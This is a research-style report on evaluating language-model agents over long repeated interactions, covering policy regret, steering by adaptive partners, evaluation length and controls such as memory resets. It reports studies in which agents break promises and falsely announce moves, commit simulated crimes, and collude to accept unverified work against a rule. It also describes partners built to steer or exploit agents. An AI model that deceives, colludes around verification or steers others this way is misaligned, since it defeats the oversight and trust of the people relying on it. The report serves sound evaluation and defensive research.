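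A guarantee is possible when the partner's response depends only on the agent's current move and the m moves before it. For tit-for-tat, m is 1. To get it, the agent divides the match into blocks of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and gives the block's average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as a single round's payoff.

Tit-for-tat shows why judging behaviour over several rounds helps. An agent that judges each move by that round's payoff always finds defection better. Suppose it instead compares average payoffs over blocks of ten rounds. If it cooperates for a block after a block of defection, it gets 0 once and 3 nine times, an average of 2.7. If it defects for a block after a block of cooperation, it gets 5 once and 1 nine times, an average of 1.4. This comparison favours defection as much as possible, but cooperation still has the higher average for any block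 of at least four rounds.

If the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), for payoffs between 0 and 1, the policy regret of the agent that uses blocks is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ blocks. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the partner is still reacting to the previous block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, whose external regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the best block length grows as T^(1/3) and policy regret grows as T^(2/3).

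With their figures for EXP3, an agent with two actions facing a partner with m = 1 has an average policy regret of at most about 0.43 after 1,000 rounds and 0.04 after a million. After 80 rounds, the bound is still above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### When low regret on one measure means high regret on the other

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent sometimes cannot have both low policy regret and low external regret. In the paper's example, the agent's payoff depends on its previous two actions. If they were the same, it gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it gets 0 whatever it does.

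An agent that always repeats one action averages 1/2, so its policy regret is zero. But in each round it would have earned 1 by switching, so its external regret is 1/2 per round. An agent that alternates between two actions always gets 0. It couldn't have done better in any single round by acting differently, so its external regret is zero, but its policy regret is 1/2 per round.

The payoffs in the paper's summary of the proof allow an exception, because an agent that alternates between two actions, playing each twice in a row, also averages 1/2 and has no regret on either measure. If the payoff for a change is 0.9 instead of 1, the exception disappears and every agent has high regret on at least one measure.

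Arora, Dinitz and colleagues think such conflicts are unlikely when the partner pursues its own payoff. They prove that if both players use *stable* no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last m moves has little effect on its behaviour. EXP3 and exponential weights are stable as long as m grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

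Tit-for-tat is not stable, because changing one move reverses its response. The result is also limited to recent moves, since its version of policy regret measures only what the agent would have gained by switching to a fixed action for a few rounds. This excludes what the agent could have gained by changing a slow learner's behaviour over thousands of rounds.

### Extensions to repeated games and partial information

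*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) also considers alternative strategies that respond to the history of play, such as tit-for-tat. Its measure, *repeated policy regret*, is the extra payoff the agent could have had from the best alternative strategy if its partner had kept the same rules for responding to the history. The partner's moves could therefore differ from the ones it actually made.

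External regret and repeated policy regret differ when two players use tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Both cooperate throughout and get 0.6 per round. External regret holds the partner's moves fixed, so defecting would have earned 1.0 and regret grows by 0.4 every round. Repeated policy regret accounts for the partner's reactions. Defecting before the last round would lose more in later rounds than it gains immediately, so a player can profit only by defecting in the last round, and regret is at most 0.4 for the entire match. After 100 rounds, external regret is 40 and repeated policy regret is 0.4. A tester who used external regret would count the players' cooperation as a serious mistake.

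Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues also show that a partner with a short memory can still be unforgiving. In one of their proofs, the partner's second move depends on the agent's first, and from the third round on the partner repeats its own last move. It remembers only one round, but repeating its move preserves the effect of the agent's opening for the rest of the match. The 2012 guarantee does not cover such a partner, because the partner's response depends on a move the agent made long ago.

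The algorithms guarantee low repeated policy regret only if the influence of old moves fades. One algorithm, which uses a simplified version of the measure, requires that influence to fade very fast. In a two-player game, a partner that cooperates with probability 0.8 after one history would have to cooperate with probability between about 0.77 and 0.83 after every other history, which excludes tit-for-tat. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions if the partner has a bounded memory, sometimes moves at random and changes its rules slowly. The random moves eventually erase the effect of an early defection. This algorithm may need 16 times as many rounds to halve its average regret.

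*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to games in which the agent sees only part of the situation. The game is played in episodes, and the partner's behaviour in each episode is a fixed function of the agent's last m policies. Regret again compares the agent's results with those of a single policy used from the start, including how the partner would have reacted to that policy.

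Arora's algorithm keeps the same policy for a stretch of episodes. The maximum length of a stretch doubles each time, and the algorithm ends a stretch early if the data contradict its model of the game. Because it rarely changes policy, it spends few episodes waiting for the partner to adjust. Its policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, and Arora proves that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general.

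The guarantee requires observations that reveal enough about the hidden situation, and a partner whose behaviour does not change completely after a small change of policy. Arora also extends it to partners whose memory has no fixed limit but fades at a constant rate. These guarantees still do not cover a partner that holds a permanent grudge, even though its rule can be as simple as cooperating only after both players have cooperated.

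### Agents that score alike at first and separate later

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) provides evidence that a short test can miss a large change in language-model agents. In each episode of its simulation, six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade once a year for five simulated years. The simulation carries out the signed agreements every quarter, as far as exporters' production allows, and scores each country on growth, inflation, unemployment and trade.

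Kong and colleagues compared two versions of an agent called TACTIC, both based on GPT-4o-mini with fixed weights. The adaptive version carried records of past agreements, profiles of its opponents and notes on strategy from one episode to the next. The static version had the same tools within an episode but started each one from scratch. Each version controlled three countries for 20 episodes against the same type of opponent, using three random seeds.

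| Agent | Average score, episodes 1–3 | Average score, episodes 18–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| Static | 58.4 | 65.2 |

A tester who stopped after three episodes would have found no meaningful difference between the adaptive and static agents, but by the end the adaptive agent was 8 points ahead. That lead is a more reliable measure of what the adaptive agent learned than its total improvement of 15 points. The static agent gained 6.8 points without carrying anything over between episodes, which Kong and colleagues do not explain, so only about 8 of the adaptive agent's 15 points can be credited to its memory across episodes.

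This is evidence of slow adaptation rather than steering, because the opponent kept no memory across episodes and did not try to change how the agent would behave later. But the adaptive agent's memory rates each opponent's trustworthiness, predictability and willingness to concede, based on what the opponent signs and delivers. An opponent could therefore earn a good rating in small deals and exploit it in a large one, though Kong and colleagues did not test this. They also caution that they designed the agent and the benchmark together, and that their samples are too small for strong claims of statistical significance.

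Ending an evaluation when the parties reach a deal can be misleading too. In a separate set of 100 games, TACTIC reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8, while a simpler agent without memory reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 57.1. Some agreements failed the simulation's checks, and others were valid but led to little trade because the exporter had no spare capacity. The difference in value appeared only after the simulation carried out the deals.

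### Losses that appear in the first round

In other cases a short test is enough. In *When Agents Lie*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, publicly announced what they would do, and then chose their actual action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

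The largest losses came in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Each expensive order takes 1.2 points from everyone at the table, including the diner who placed it, and gives that diner 5. A diner therefore always scores 3.8 points more by ordering the expensive meal.

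| Group | Llama agent's average | Other agents' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 1.55 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.60 |

These gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Shi and colleagues think the models understood announcements differently. Llama tended to treat them as commitments and ordered the cheap meal when the others said they would. The GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive meal regardless of what Llama announced. Judging from the payoffs, Llama chose the cheap meal in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. When Llama announced last, after hearing the others, it did even worse, averaging 0.23 and −0.10.

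Shi and colleagues describe the gap as an immediate consequence of this mismatch rather than a learned strategy. The Llama agent was exploited from the start, not steered into a worse position, so a one-round test, repeated often enough to average out chance, would have revealed the problem. The steady gap does not show how the same agent would respond to a partner that kept its promises for the first 40 rounds and then broke them. The gap also depends on the game. It was at most 0.45 in public goods and below 0.40 in three of the other games.

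A one-round test would have been misleading about how often agents break promises, however. In all-Claude groups playing the Diner's Dilemma, every agent broke its promise in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second. The rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all of them lose, GPT agents broke 10% of their promises in the first round and 33% to 38% by the fifth.

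Payoffs can also stay constant while behaviour changes. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents, in every round all five ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points. In the first round, about 90% of them falsely announced the cheap meal. By the fourth, all of them truthfully announced the expensive one, and their average trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 5.

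## Setting up an evaluation long enough to show steering

A long match reveals steering only if something in the agent can change during the match and the partner can use that change. A tester therefore has to decide which of the agent's ways of adapting to leave enabled, how long to run the evaluation and which partners to include.

Many experiments with language models give a co-player little opportunity to steer the model. Liu and colleagues, in their study of memory, note that most earlier work on repeated games ran for no more than ten rounds. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the ten most recent rounds visible to the model. This is enough to study how a model's estimate of its partner changes as it reasons, but the partners followed fixed rules, and three of them could not respond to the model's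 moves: one always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random.

### Which channels to leave on

The evaluated agent should have the same weights, memory and context as it will have in deployment, and each should reset on the same schedule. Suppose the buyer's agent from the parts-supply example negotiates one deal a week. It reads the current negotiation in full, keeps notes on each supplier for a year, and gets new weights every 13 weeks, trained partly on its own deals. Each deal is then one episode, the notes last for about 50 episodes, and the weights change every 13.

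If testers clear the notes after each deal, they can find only steering that works within a single deal, but if they keep them for five years, they may find steering that could never happen in practice.

Even small changes to how much history an agent can see may affect its behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, Gemma-3-12B never cooperated when it could see one past round, but cooperated 74% of the time when it could see two. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 3% of the time with no history and 100% with one round. Shortening the history can therefore change an evaluation's result, and an agent with no history is not a neutral baseline.

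The tester also has to decide whether the agent's notes about one partner can affect how it deals with another. If the deployed agent keeps a single set of notes for all partners, as Chen and colleagues' simulated agents partly did, the evaluation should include some ordinary partners after a hostile one. If it keeps separate notes for each partner, every lifetime should start from the same clean copy of the agent.

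Weights are the hardest channel to reproduce, because few outside testers can retrain a commercial model. As a rough substitute, testers can fine-tune an openly available model on the recorded deals. If they don't, their result covers only the time between two weight updates.

### How long a lifetime should be

The slowest channel through which the agent changes sets one minimum on the evaluation's length. In 50 episodes, an agent that revises its notes after each deal makes 49 revisions that can affect a later deal. If its weights change every 13 episodes, they update only three times in that period. Ten weight updates, with 13 more episodes to see the effect of the last one, would take 143 episodes.

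The evaluation's minimum length also depends on how far ahead the partner plans, because a partner that gives up reward early needs enough time to gain more later. Garcia Segura and colleagues' steering agent planned over five episodes, and M-FOS planned over 100. A trained partner should also have the same horizon in the evaluation as in training, because a plan for 100 episodes may not make up for its early losses within 50.

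### Random stopping

A known last round can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* avoids this by keeping the number of rounds secret and telling the model that the game will probably continue. The matches are all the same length, so they are easy to compare. But the statement is false in the final round, and an agent that remembers earlier matches could learn when to expect the end.

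Random stopping avoids both problems. If the interaction has a 0.98 probability of continuing after each episode, it lasts 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 episodes on average. At the start of every episode, the agent can expect 50 more, counting that one, so it never has a known last episode to prepare for.

The drawback is that lengths vary widely. About half of all lifetimes end within 35 episodes and 18% within ten, while 13% last for more than 100. Even the average length of 30 lifetimes will typically differ from the expected 50 by about nine episodes. If the tester draws lengths separately for each condition, one condition may have more time for steering than another.

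*Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games* (Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer, 2022) studies this problem in experiments with people. In three cases from the literature, chance variation in match length strongly affected both the size and the direction of differences between treatments. A tester can avoid this by drawing one list of lengths in advance and using it for every partner and condition.

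Another option is *block random termination*, which Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) proposed in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*. Players finish a whole block before they learn whether the match ended during it. If a match ends in episode 12 of a 50-episode block, only the first 12 episodes count toward the score, but the tester can still use the other 38 because the agent did not know they would not count. At a continuation probability of 0.98, 36% of matches go on to a second block, and the average number of episodes played rises from 50 without blocks to 79.

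Fréchette and Yuksel compared four ways of running such games with people. Players responded to the incentives from future rounds only under methods that used random stopping, and ordinary random stopping produced the most cooperation. Players defected more when they expected longer interactions, even if the later rounds carried the same weight. A tester should therefore use the same method throughout.

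The chance that each round is the last can also change a model's behaviour. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when this chance was 10%, a Gemini model returned to cooperation after 3.4% of the rounds in which its partner had exploited it. At 25%, the figure was 1.7%, and at 75% the model always defected. An OpenAI model instead became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives models a continuation probability in some sessions and a fixed number of rounds in others.

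People's behaviour may also depend on how long they expect a game to last. Wang and colleagues found that students played differently in the first 60 rounds of a 500-round game than in a 60-round game. They suggest that expecting more rounds may be one reason. Behaviour in the opening rounds of a long evaluation may therefore differ from behaviour in a short one.

If the agent's notes carry over between episodes, the next episode still gives it a reason to cooperate in the last round of the current one. An agent that starts each episode from scratch may treat the last round as the end of the relationship, so the tester can make its episodes end at random too. With a continuation probability of 0.95 per round, an episode lasts 20 rounds on average.

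### Fixed partners

It makes sense to begin with the partners that put the least pressure on the agent, because their results help to explain the others. A fixed cooperative partner, such as one that plays tit-for-tat, gives the agent little to resist. If the agent behaves the same way at the end as at the start, then a long interaction does not by itself change its behaviour, at least with a cooperative partner. This result does not show how the agent would respond to steering.

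A tester should expect little change with an ordinary partner. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over a price for 20 episodes. The experiment covered all 49 pairings of seven prompts, which included instructions to be cunning, to care about fairness or to play tit-for-tat. Both copies could read the earlier negotiations, but in most pairings the average payoff was about the same in the last five episodes as in the first five.

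The next partner is a fixed extortioner. If the agent does not cooperate more over time, it may be refusing an unequal split, or it may not have discovered that cooperating raises its payoff. Also pairing the agent with a generous strategy that gives it the same incentive to cooperate helps distinguish these explanations. An agent that learns to cooperate with neither partner has probably failed to learn or not had enough time.

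If the agent cooperates only with the generous partner, it may be rejecting unfair treatment, or it may just be copying its partner's moves, since the generous partner cooperates more often. Either way, a partner that changes its approach when extortion fails might still be able to steer the agent.

### A partner that simulates the agent

An adaptive partner can look for weaknesses that a fixed rule would miss. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, from researchers at Google and the University of Maryland, describes a way to build one without training. A language model does the following before each of its turns in a negotiation:

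1. It reviews the earlier episodes and thinks of several different strategies, by default five. For each, it writes a candidate message and offer.
2. A second model plays the part of the opponent, imitating how the opponent behaved in earlier episodes. When unsure, it assumes the outcome that is best for the first model.
3. The two models simulate the rest of the episode once for each candidate.
4. The first model sends the candidate that led to the highest simulated payoff.

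The method adapts *fictitious play*, a procedure from game theory in which a player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. An exact average is impossible in free text because the same message rarely occurs twice, so the method uses the imitating model instead. The accuracy of the simulation therefore depends on the accuracy of the imitation. Suppose that at each of the opponent's five turns, the imitation gives every set of possible replies a probability within 0.05 of the true one. The researchers prove that the predicted payoff is then wrong by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

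Tests of the method used two games, each played for 20 episodes of up to ten turns. In the buyer-seller game, an item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, so there are 20 points to divide. In the other game, each player has 25 units of a good that it values little and 5 of a good that it values highly, so both can gain by trading. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could read all the earlier episodes.

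The table shows how much each of three models gained in the buyer-seller game compared with the same model without the method. The figures are probably percentages of the amount at stake, but the paper's tables do not state the unit.

| Model | Simulation, as buyer | Simulation, as seller | Longer reasoning alone, as buyer | Longer reasoning alone, as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
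| Qwen3 | +10.0 | +18.5 | −0.4 | +11.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +4.8 | +14.7 | – | – |

Across both games, simulation had the highest average in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of its leads could easily be due to chance. Simulation also helped Gemini against opponents that adapted in other ways.

Used as an evaluation partner, this method would test whether the agent loses out to one that studies its habits. A null result would mean that the agent's past behaviour gave the partner nothing useful to exploit. It would be weaker evidence about steering, because the method simulates only to the end of the current episode and treats the agent's behaviour as fixed. Such a partner has no reason to make a sacrifice now to change how the agent behaves ten episodes later.

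A tester could extend the simulation over several episodes and let the simulated agent take notes between them, but nobody appears to have tried this. The partner might not be harmful, since the two players' total gain in the trading game was highest when both used the method.

### A trained shaper or a cheaper stand-in

The strongest co-player is a shaper trained against the evaluated agent over whole lifetimes. If it fails to change the agent's behaviour, that is the best evidence that the agent resists steering, provided the same training produces a shaper that can steer some other agent. Without that check, poor training could also explain the failure. Even with that check, the result covers only the shapers that this training can find.

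Training a shaper for 100 steps of 16 lifetimes each, with lifetimes of 50 episodes of 20 rounds, would require 1.6 million decisions from the evaluated agent. Training it against a smaller model with the same kind of memory would take less compute. It is uncertain how well the shaper's tactics would then carry over to the evaluated agent, since Garcia Segura and colleagues tested their steering agents only with the partners those agents had trained alongside.

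Another stand-in is a set of scripts that cooperate for different lengths of time before becoming more demanding. The tester tries the scripts in trial lifetimes, picks the most effective one, and then uses it in new lifetimes. Even if the agent resists either stand-in, a shaper trained directly against that agent might still succeed.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose the evaluation uses five partners: tit-for-tat, an extortioner, a generous strategy, a simulating partner and a shaper or stand-in. In one condition, the agent's memory carries over between episodes, and in the other, the tester clears it after each episode. Each combination of partner and condition gets 30 lifetimes of 50 episodes on average, with 20 rounds per episode.

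That makes 5 × 2 × 30 = 300 lifetimes, 15,000 episodes and 300,000 decisions by the evaluated agent. If the agent reads 2,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) before each decision, it reads 600 million tokens. At an assumed $2 per million, this would cost $1,200, and the agent's output would cost extra.

The estimate depends heavily on how much history the agent reads. When memory carries over through a lifetime of exactly 50 episodes, the average decision comes after about 500 earlier rounds. At 20 tokens per round, a record of moves would add 10,000 tokens to each of the 150,000 decisions in that condition, or 1.5 billion in total. Messages of 200 tokens per round would add 15 billion. Random stopping roughly doubles these totals, because a few very long lifetimes contain a large share of the decisions.

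Partners can use more compute than the evaluated agent. The three fixed strategies need almost none, but in the simulation experiments Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens with four candidates as without the method, and about 29 times as many with ten. If an ordinary decision takes 2,000 tokens, a simulating partner with four candidates would need about 1.3 billion tokens for its 60,000 decisions, more than twice as many as the evaluated agent reads in the whole evaluation. Ten candidates would add little, since Gemini's gain was 12.1 with four and 12.7 with ten.

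### What savings can hide

Replacing the full history with a summary saves the most, but the summary may leave out whatever was steering the agent. If it drops an early defection, for example, it could restore cooperation, as the invented records did in Liu and colleagues' trust game.

Simple counts omit the order of events. Suppose the agent always cooperates. One partner cooperates for 40 rounds and then defects for 40, while another alternates between the two for 80 rounds. Both give counts of 40 rounds of mutual cooperation and 40 of exploitation, although only the first partner has stopped cooperating. If the deployed agent writes its own summaries, the evaluation should use them. A summary that the tester adds only to save money changes the agent being tested.

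Early stopping has a similar weakness. A rule that ends a lifetime once the agent's behaviour has settled would end this 80-round match during the first 40 rounds, when both sides are cooperating. It is safer to stop only after the partner's full planning length has passed. A tester could instead stop as soon as the agent has conceded a set amount. That would show that the agent can be steered, but not how much more it would have conceded or whether it would have recovered, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Chen and colleagues' election scenario.

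Running fewer lifetimes is risky because long interactions can vary widely between runs. In Liu and colleagues' traveller's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated an average of 34% of the time across three runs when it could see 40 past rounds, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. This implies that the model mostly cooperated in one run and rarely did in the other two. A tester who did only one run would have reported one of these outcomes as typical.

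Running the cheap partners first is a less risky way to save money. If the agent gives in to a fixed extortioner, the tester knows it can be steered and needs the expensive partners only to find out how much worse the damage could get.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for long evaluations, a simulated town with more than 40 locations. Language-model agents live there continuously and use over 120 tools to move around, talk, trade, write and vote. They receive real weather and news. They need energy to survive and must spend credits to recharge it. A proposal passes if 70% of voters approve.

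Each agent has three kinds of memory: an automatic log of events, a diary it writes, and a record of its relationships with the other agents. All three carry over from day to day, so one agent's behaviour can influence another's much later.

In the published study, five worlds ran in parallel for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same roles. Four of the worlds each used a single model. The fifth had two Claude agents, three Gemini, three Grok and two GPT-5-mini. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents' instructions mentioned punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, so the set-up encouraged some of the conflict. The table gives thefts, assaults and arson as a share of all actions.

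| Model | Survivors out of ten in its own world | Crimes in its own world | Crimes in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Most of the differences between worlds appeared early. Crime rates had diverged within the first week, and all the Grok agents were dead within four days. Akkil and colleagues think early behaviour might predict later outcomes, but they did not test this.

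Other developments took longer. In the mixed world, where three agents survived, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, so ending the test during the rise would have made the outcome look worse. On day 12, a Claude agent in that world published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions to be checked later. The analysis cited four earlier papers written inside the simulation, one of them by the other Claude agent.

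Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents take on the norms of those around them. Grok's much lower crime rate in the mixed world fits this idea, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Claude's crime rate rose from zero because of three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 crimes, while the third committed only three. So agents using the same model in the same world differed far more than Gemini's averages did between worlds.

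The main weakness is that the published figures come from one run per world. The researchers ran each set-up several times and chose a run they considered representative. They report that the general outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied, and they do not say by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a difference such as 5.3% against 4.2% is larger than chance would produce.

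None of the agents had the task of steering another. The platform can include an agent that deceives or manipulates the rest, but this study did not use one. A test of steering would need several runs with such an agent and several with an ordinary agent in its place.

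## Measuring what the co-player changed

Even a large change in an agent's behaviour over a long evaluation does not by itself show that its partner caused the change. To test for this, a tester compares lifetimes with the steering partner to lifetimes in which the partner or the agent's memory was different. The tester should choose the outcome measures before seeing results, because a record of 1,000 rounds is likely to contain some striking change by chance.

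### Outcome measures

The most direct measure of concession is the change in cooperation, or in the share the agent gives up, from early to late episodes. In a lifetime of 50 episodes, a tester might compare episodes 1–10 with episodes 41–50. In a prisoner's dilemma, the tester also needs the partner's cooperation rate to see whether the partner cooperated more in return. The measure also has a ceiling, because if an agent accepts a poor share in 90% of deals from the start, that rate can rise by only 10 percentage points, even if the agent loses more than any other.

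A tester can measure escalation by counting the rounds from a single provocation until the agent cooperates again. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines retaliation as a defection in the round after the opponent's defection, and forgivingness as the share of the opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation. Counting rounds is better because both definitions cover only the next round, so an agent that defects once in reply would get the same score as one that defects for 20 rounds.

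*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a provocation test in a game where each agent chooses a quantity and lower quantities are more cooperative. The experimenters set the opponent's quantity to 5.625 in round 6, and the agent retaliated with 5.0. In round 7 they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the agent lowered its own to 3.75. The retaliation was short, but the opponent's concession may have ended it. Returning the opponent to its normal behaviour instead would show how long the agent retaliates without a concession. The agent also raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, near the end of the game, so a provocation that late would be hard to interpret.

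The cumulative payoff lost is the agent's total payoff in a comparison case minus its actual total with the steering partner. If the comparison case is play with an ordinary partner, the difference measures how much worse the steering partner was for the agent. If it is a different policy played against the same partner, the difference is called policy regret and measures how much payoff the agent lost through its own behaviour. An agent that quickly learns to defect against a constant defector has almost no policy regret, even though it earns much less than it would with an ordinary partner.

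Recovery is how far and how quickly the agent returns to its earlier behaviour after the steering partner leaves. An agent that recovers at once has changed only how it treats that partner, but if it does not recover, the change also affects its other partners.

### Four controls

| Control | What the tester does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Partner with an unchanging policy | Keeps the partner's rule the same throughout | That the same change would have occurred without the partner adapting |
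| Replay of recorded moves | Repeats a partner's moves from another lifetime, whatever the agent does | That the sequence of moves was enough, without any response to the agent |
| Memory reset midway | Clears the agent's history and lets the same partner continue | That the partner's current behaviour is enough, without the history |
| Neutral partner before and after | Tests the agent with the same ordinary partner both times | That the agent changed only towards the steering partner |

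The unchanging partner can be an ordinary one, such as tit-for-tat, or the steering partner with its policy frozen. An ordinary partner shows how much the agent drifts over that many rounds anyway. If the agent concedes as much to the frozen partner as to the adapting one, the steering partner did not need to adapt, but it may still have influenced the agent. Press and Dyson's extortioners, for example, steer with a rule that never changes.

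A replay should use the partner's moves recorded in a lifetime with another copy of the agent. If the agent concedes less than it did in live play, the partner's responses to its moves mattered. If it concedes just as much, a prepared script is enough to steer it. The partner that cooperates for 40 rounds and then defects follows such a script, so replaying its moves would have the same effect as live play. Replays work less well in negotiations, where a recorded reply such as "I accept 45" makes no sense if the agent has just asked for 50.

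The tests with a neutral partner should use copies of the agent, so that testing doesn't change the memory the agent takes into the rest of its lifetime.

### The DUOS replay

Lee and colleagues used a frozen policy to check how DUOS, their learned update rule, made a naive learner cooperate. In the normal run, DUOS changed its policy after each match of 20 rounds. For the control, they took DUOS's policy from the 50th and last match and played it unchanged in every match. The learner began with the same policy in both runs.

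| | DUOS adapts | Final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's payoff per round over the lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's payoff per round over the lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final policy exploits a learner that already cooperates, but it does not teach a new learner to cooperate. The learner's cooperation in the normal run therefore depended on DUOS's earlier policies. A tester who paired a new agent with only the final policy would have seen mostly mutual defection and might have judged DUOS fairly harmless.

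Over a 1,000-round lifetime, the learner lost about 245 points compared with the control, while DUOS gained about 2,540. The learner's payoff alone would have been a poor measure of how much its behaviour had changed.

This control replays a policy rather than recorded moves. It shows that DUOS's policy had to change over time, but not that the changes had to respond to this particular learner. To test that, an experimenter could take the 50 policies that DUOS used with one learner and play them in the same order against another. If the second learner also ended up cooperating, the sequence would have been enough without adapting to that learner.

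### Resetting and moving memory

Resetting an agent's memory can show whether its record of past interactions sustains its changed behaviour. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of language-model agents that repeatedly checked each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The log was too long to send, so following the rule meant rejecting the work, but the agents usually earned more by accepting it.

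Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes. He then resumed it several times, making one change each time. This save-and-branch design compares branches of the same history, so differences in how the pairs began to collude cannot explain the results. He used 15 histories each for GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

In one branch, Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one of the agents with a copy that had no memory. The new agent never accepted unverified work. The remaining GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents partly recovered, accepting it in 73% and 56% of their verdicts, down from 88% and 100% with their former partners. The remaining DeepSeek agents hardly changed and still accepted it in 99% of verdicts. When Cahyono cleared both agents' memories after stopping the reward, no pair colluded again.

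Neither agent's task was to steer the other, and the reward had given both an incentive to break the rule. The experiment is therefore evidence of how changed behaviour can persist after a partner leaves, but not of how a partner can cause the change.

Partial resets usually failed to stop the collusion. When Cahyono deleted only the past messages, only the agents' private reflections or only the reasons given for each reward, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. It stopped only for GPT-6-Luna without its past messages. A tester who cleared an agent's notes but left the transcript could therefore wrongly conclude that memory had nothing to do with the change. A more gradual test varies how much history the agent can see, as Liu and colleagues did.

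A reset also removes whatever the agent learned through ordinary interaction. The tester should therefore reset the control agents at the same point and compare the resulting changes in behaviour.

Testers can also move memory from one agent to another. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swapped agents' memories and conversation histories while keeping their assigned personalities in place, and also did the reverse. Agents tended to behave more like the agent whose history they received, although one agent kept behaving like itself after either swap, and there were only six transfers. In a steering evaluation, the tester could give a steered agent's memory to a fresh copy. If the copy then concedes to a neutral partner, the memory alone is enough to reproduce the change.

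### A worked example

Suppose a tester evaluates copies of the buyer's agent from the parts-supply example, each over a lifetime of 50 deals. Some copies deal with a steering supplier and others with a control supplier that follows a fixed, ordinary policy. The tester counts a concession whenever the agent accepts less than half of the gain without getting anything in return. Each copy also negotiates with a neutral supplier before the first deal and after the last.

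| | Neutral supplier, before | First ten deals | Last ten deals | Neutral supplier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering supplier | 10% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| Control supplier | 10% | 10% | 18% | 12% |

Concessions rise by 24 points with the steering supplier and by 8 with the control. The steering supplier's effect is the difference between these changes:

(34 − 10) − (18 − 10) = 16 points.

With the neutral supplier afterwards, the two groups of agents concede in 22% and 12% of deals. They started at the same level, so the 10-point gap is carry-over, which would also affect the agent's next supplier. The gap has shrunk from 16 points, so about 6 points depended on the steering supplier being present.

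The tester can also estimate the cost. If the gap grows steadily over the lifetime, it averages about 8 points, or four extra concessions in 50 deals. At 20 euros per concession, the buyer loses about 80 euros per lifetime to the steering supplier. An agent that made fewer but larger concessions could lose more, so the tester should report the money lost as well as the concession rate.

### Why the lifetime is the unit of analysis

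Suppose each group in the example has 30 lifetimes, so that the last ten deals of each give 300 observations per group. If all deals were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point effect would run from about 8 to 24 points. But the deals in a lifetime share a history, so one early concession may lead to many later ones. If the change in the concession rate varies between lifetimes with a standard deviation of 30 points, the correct interval runs from just above 0 to about 32 points.

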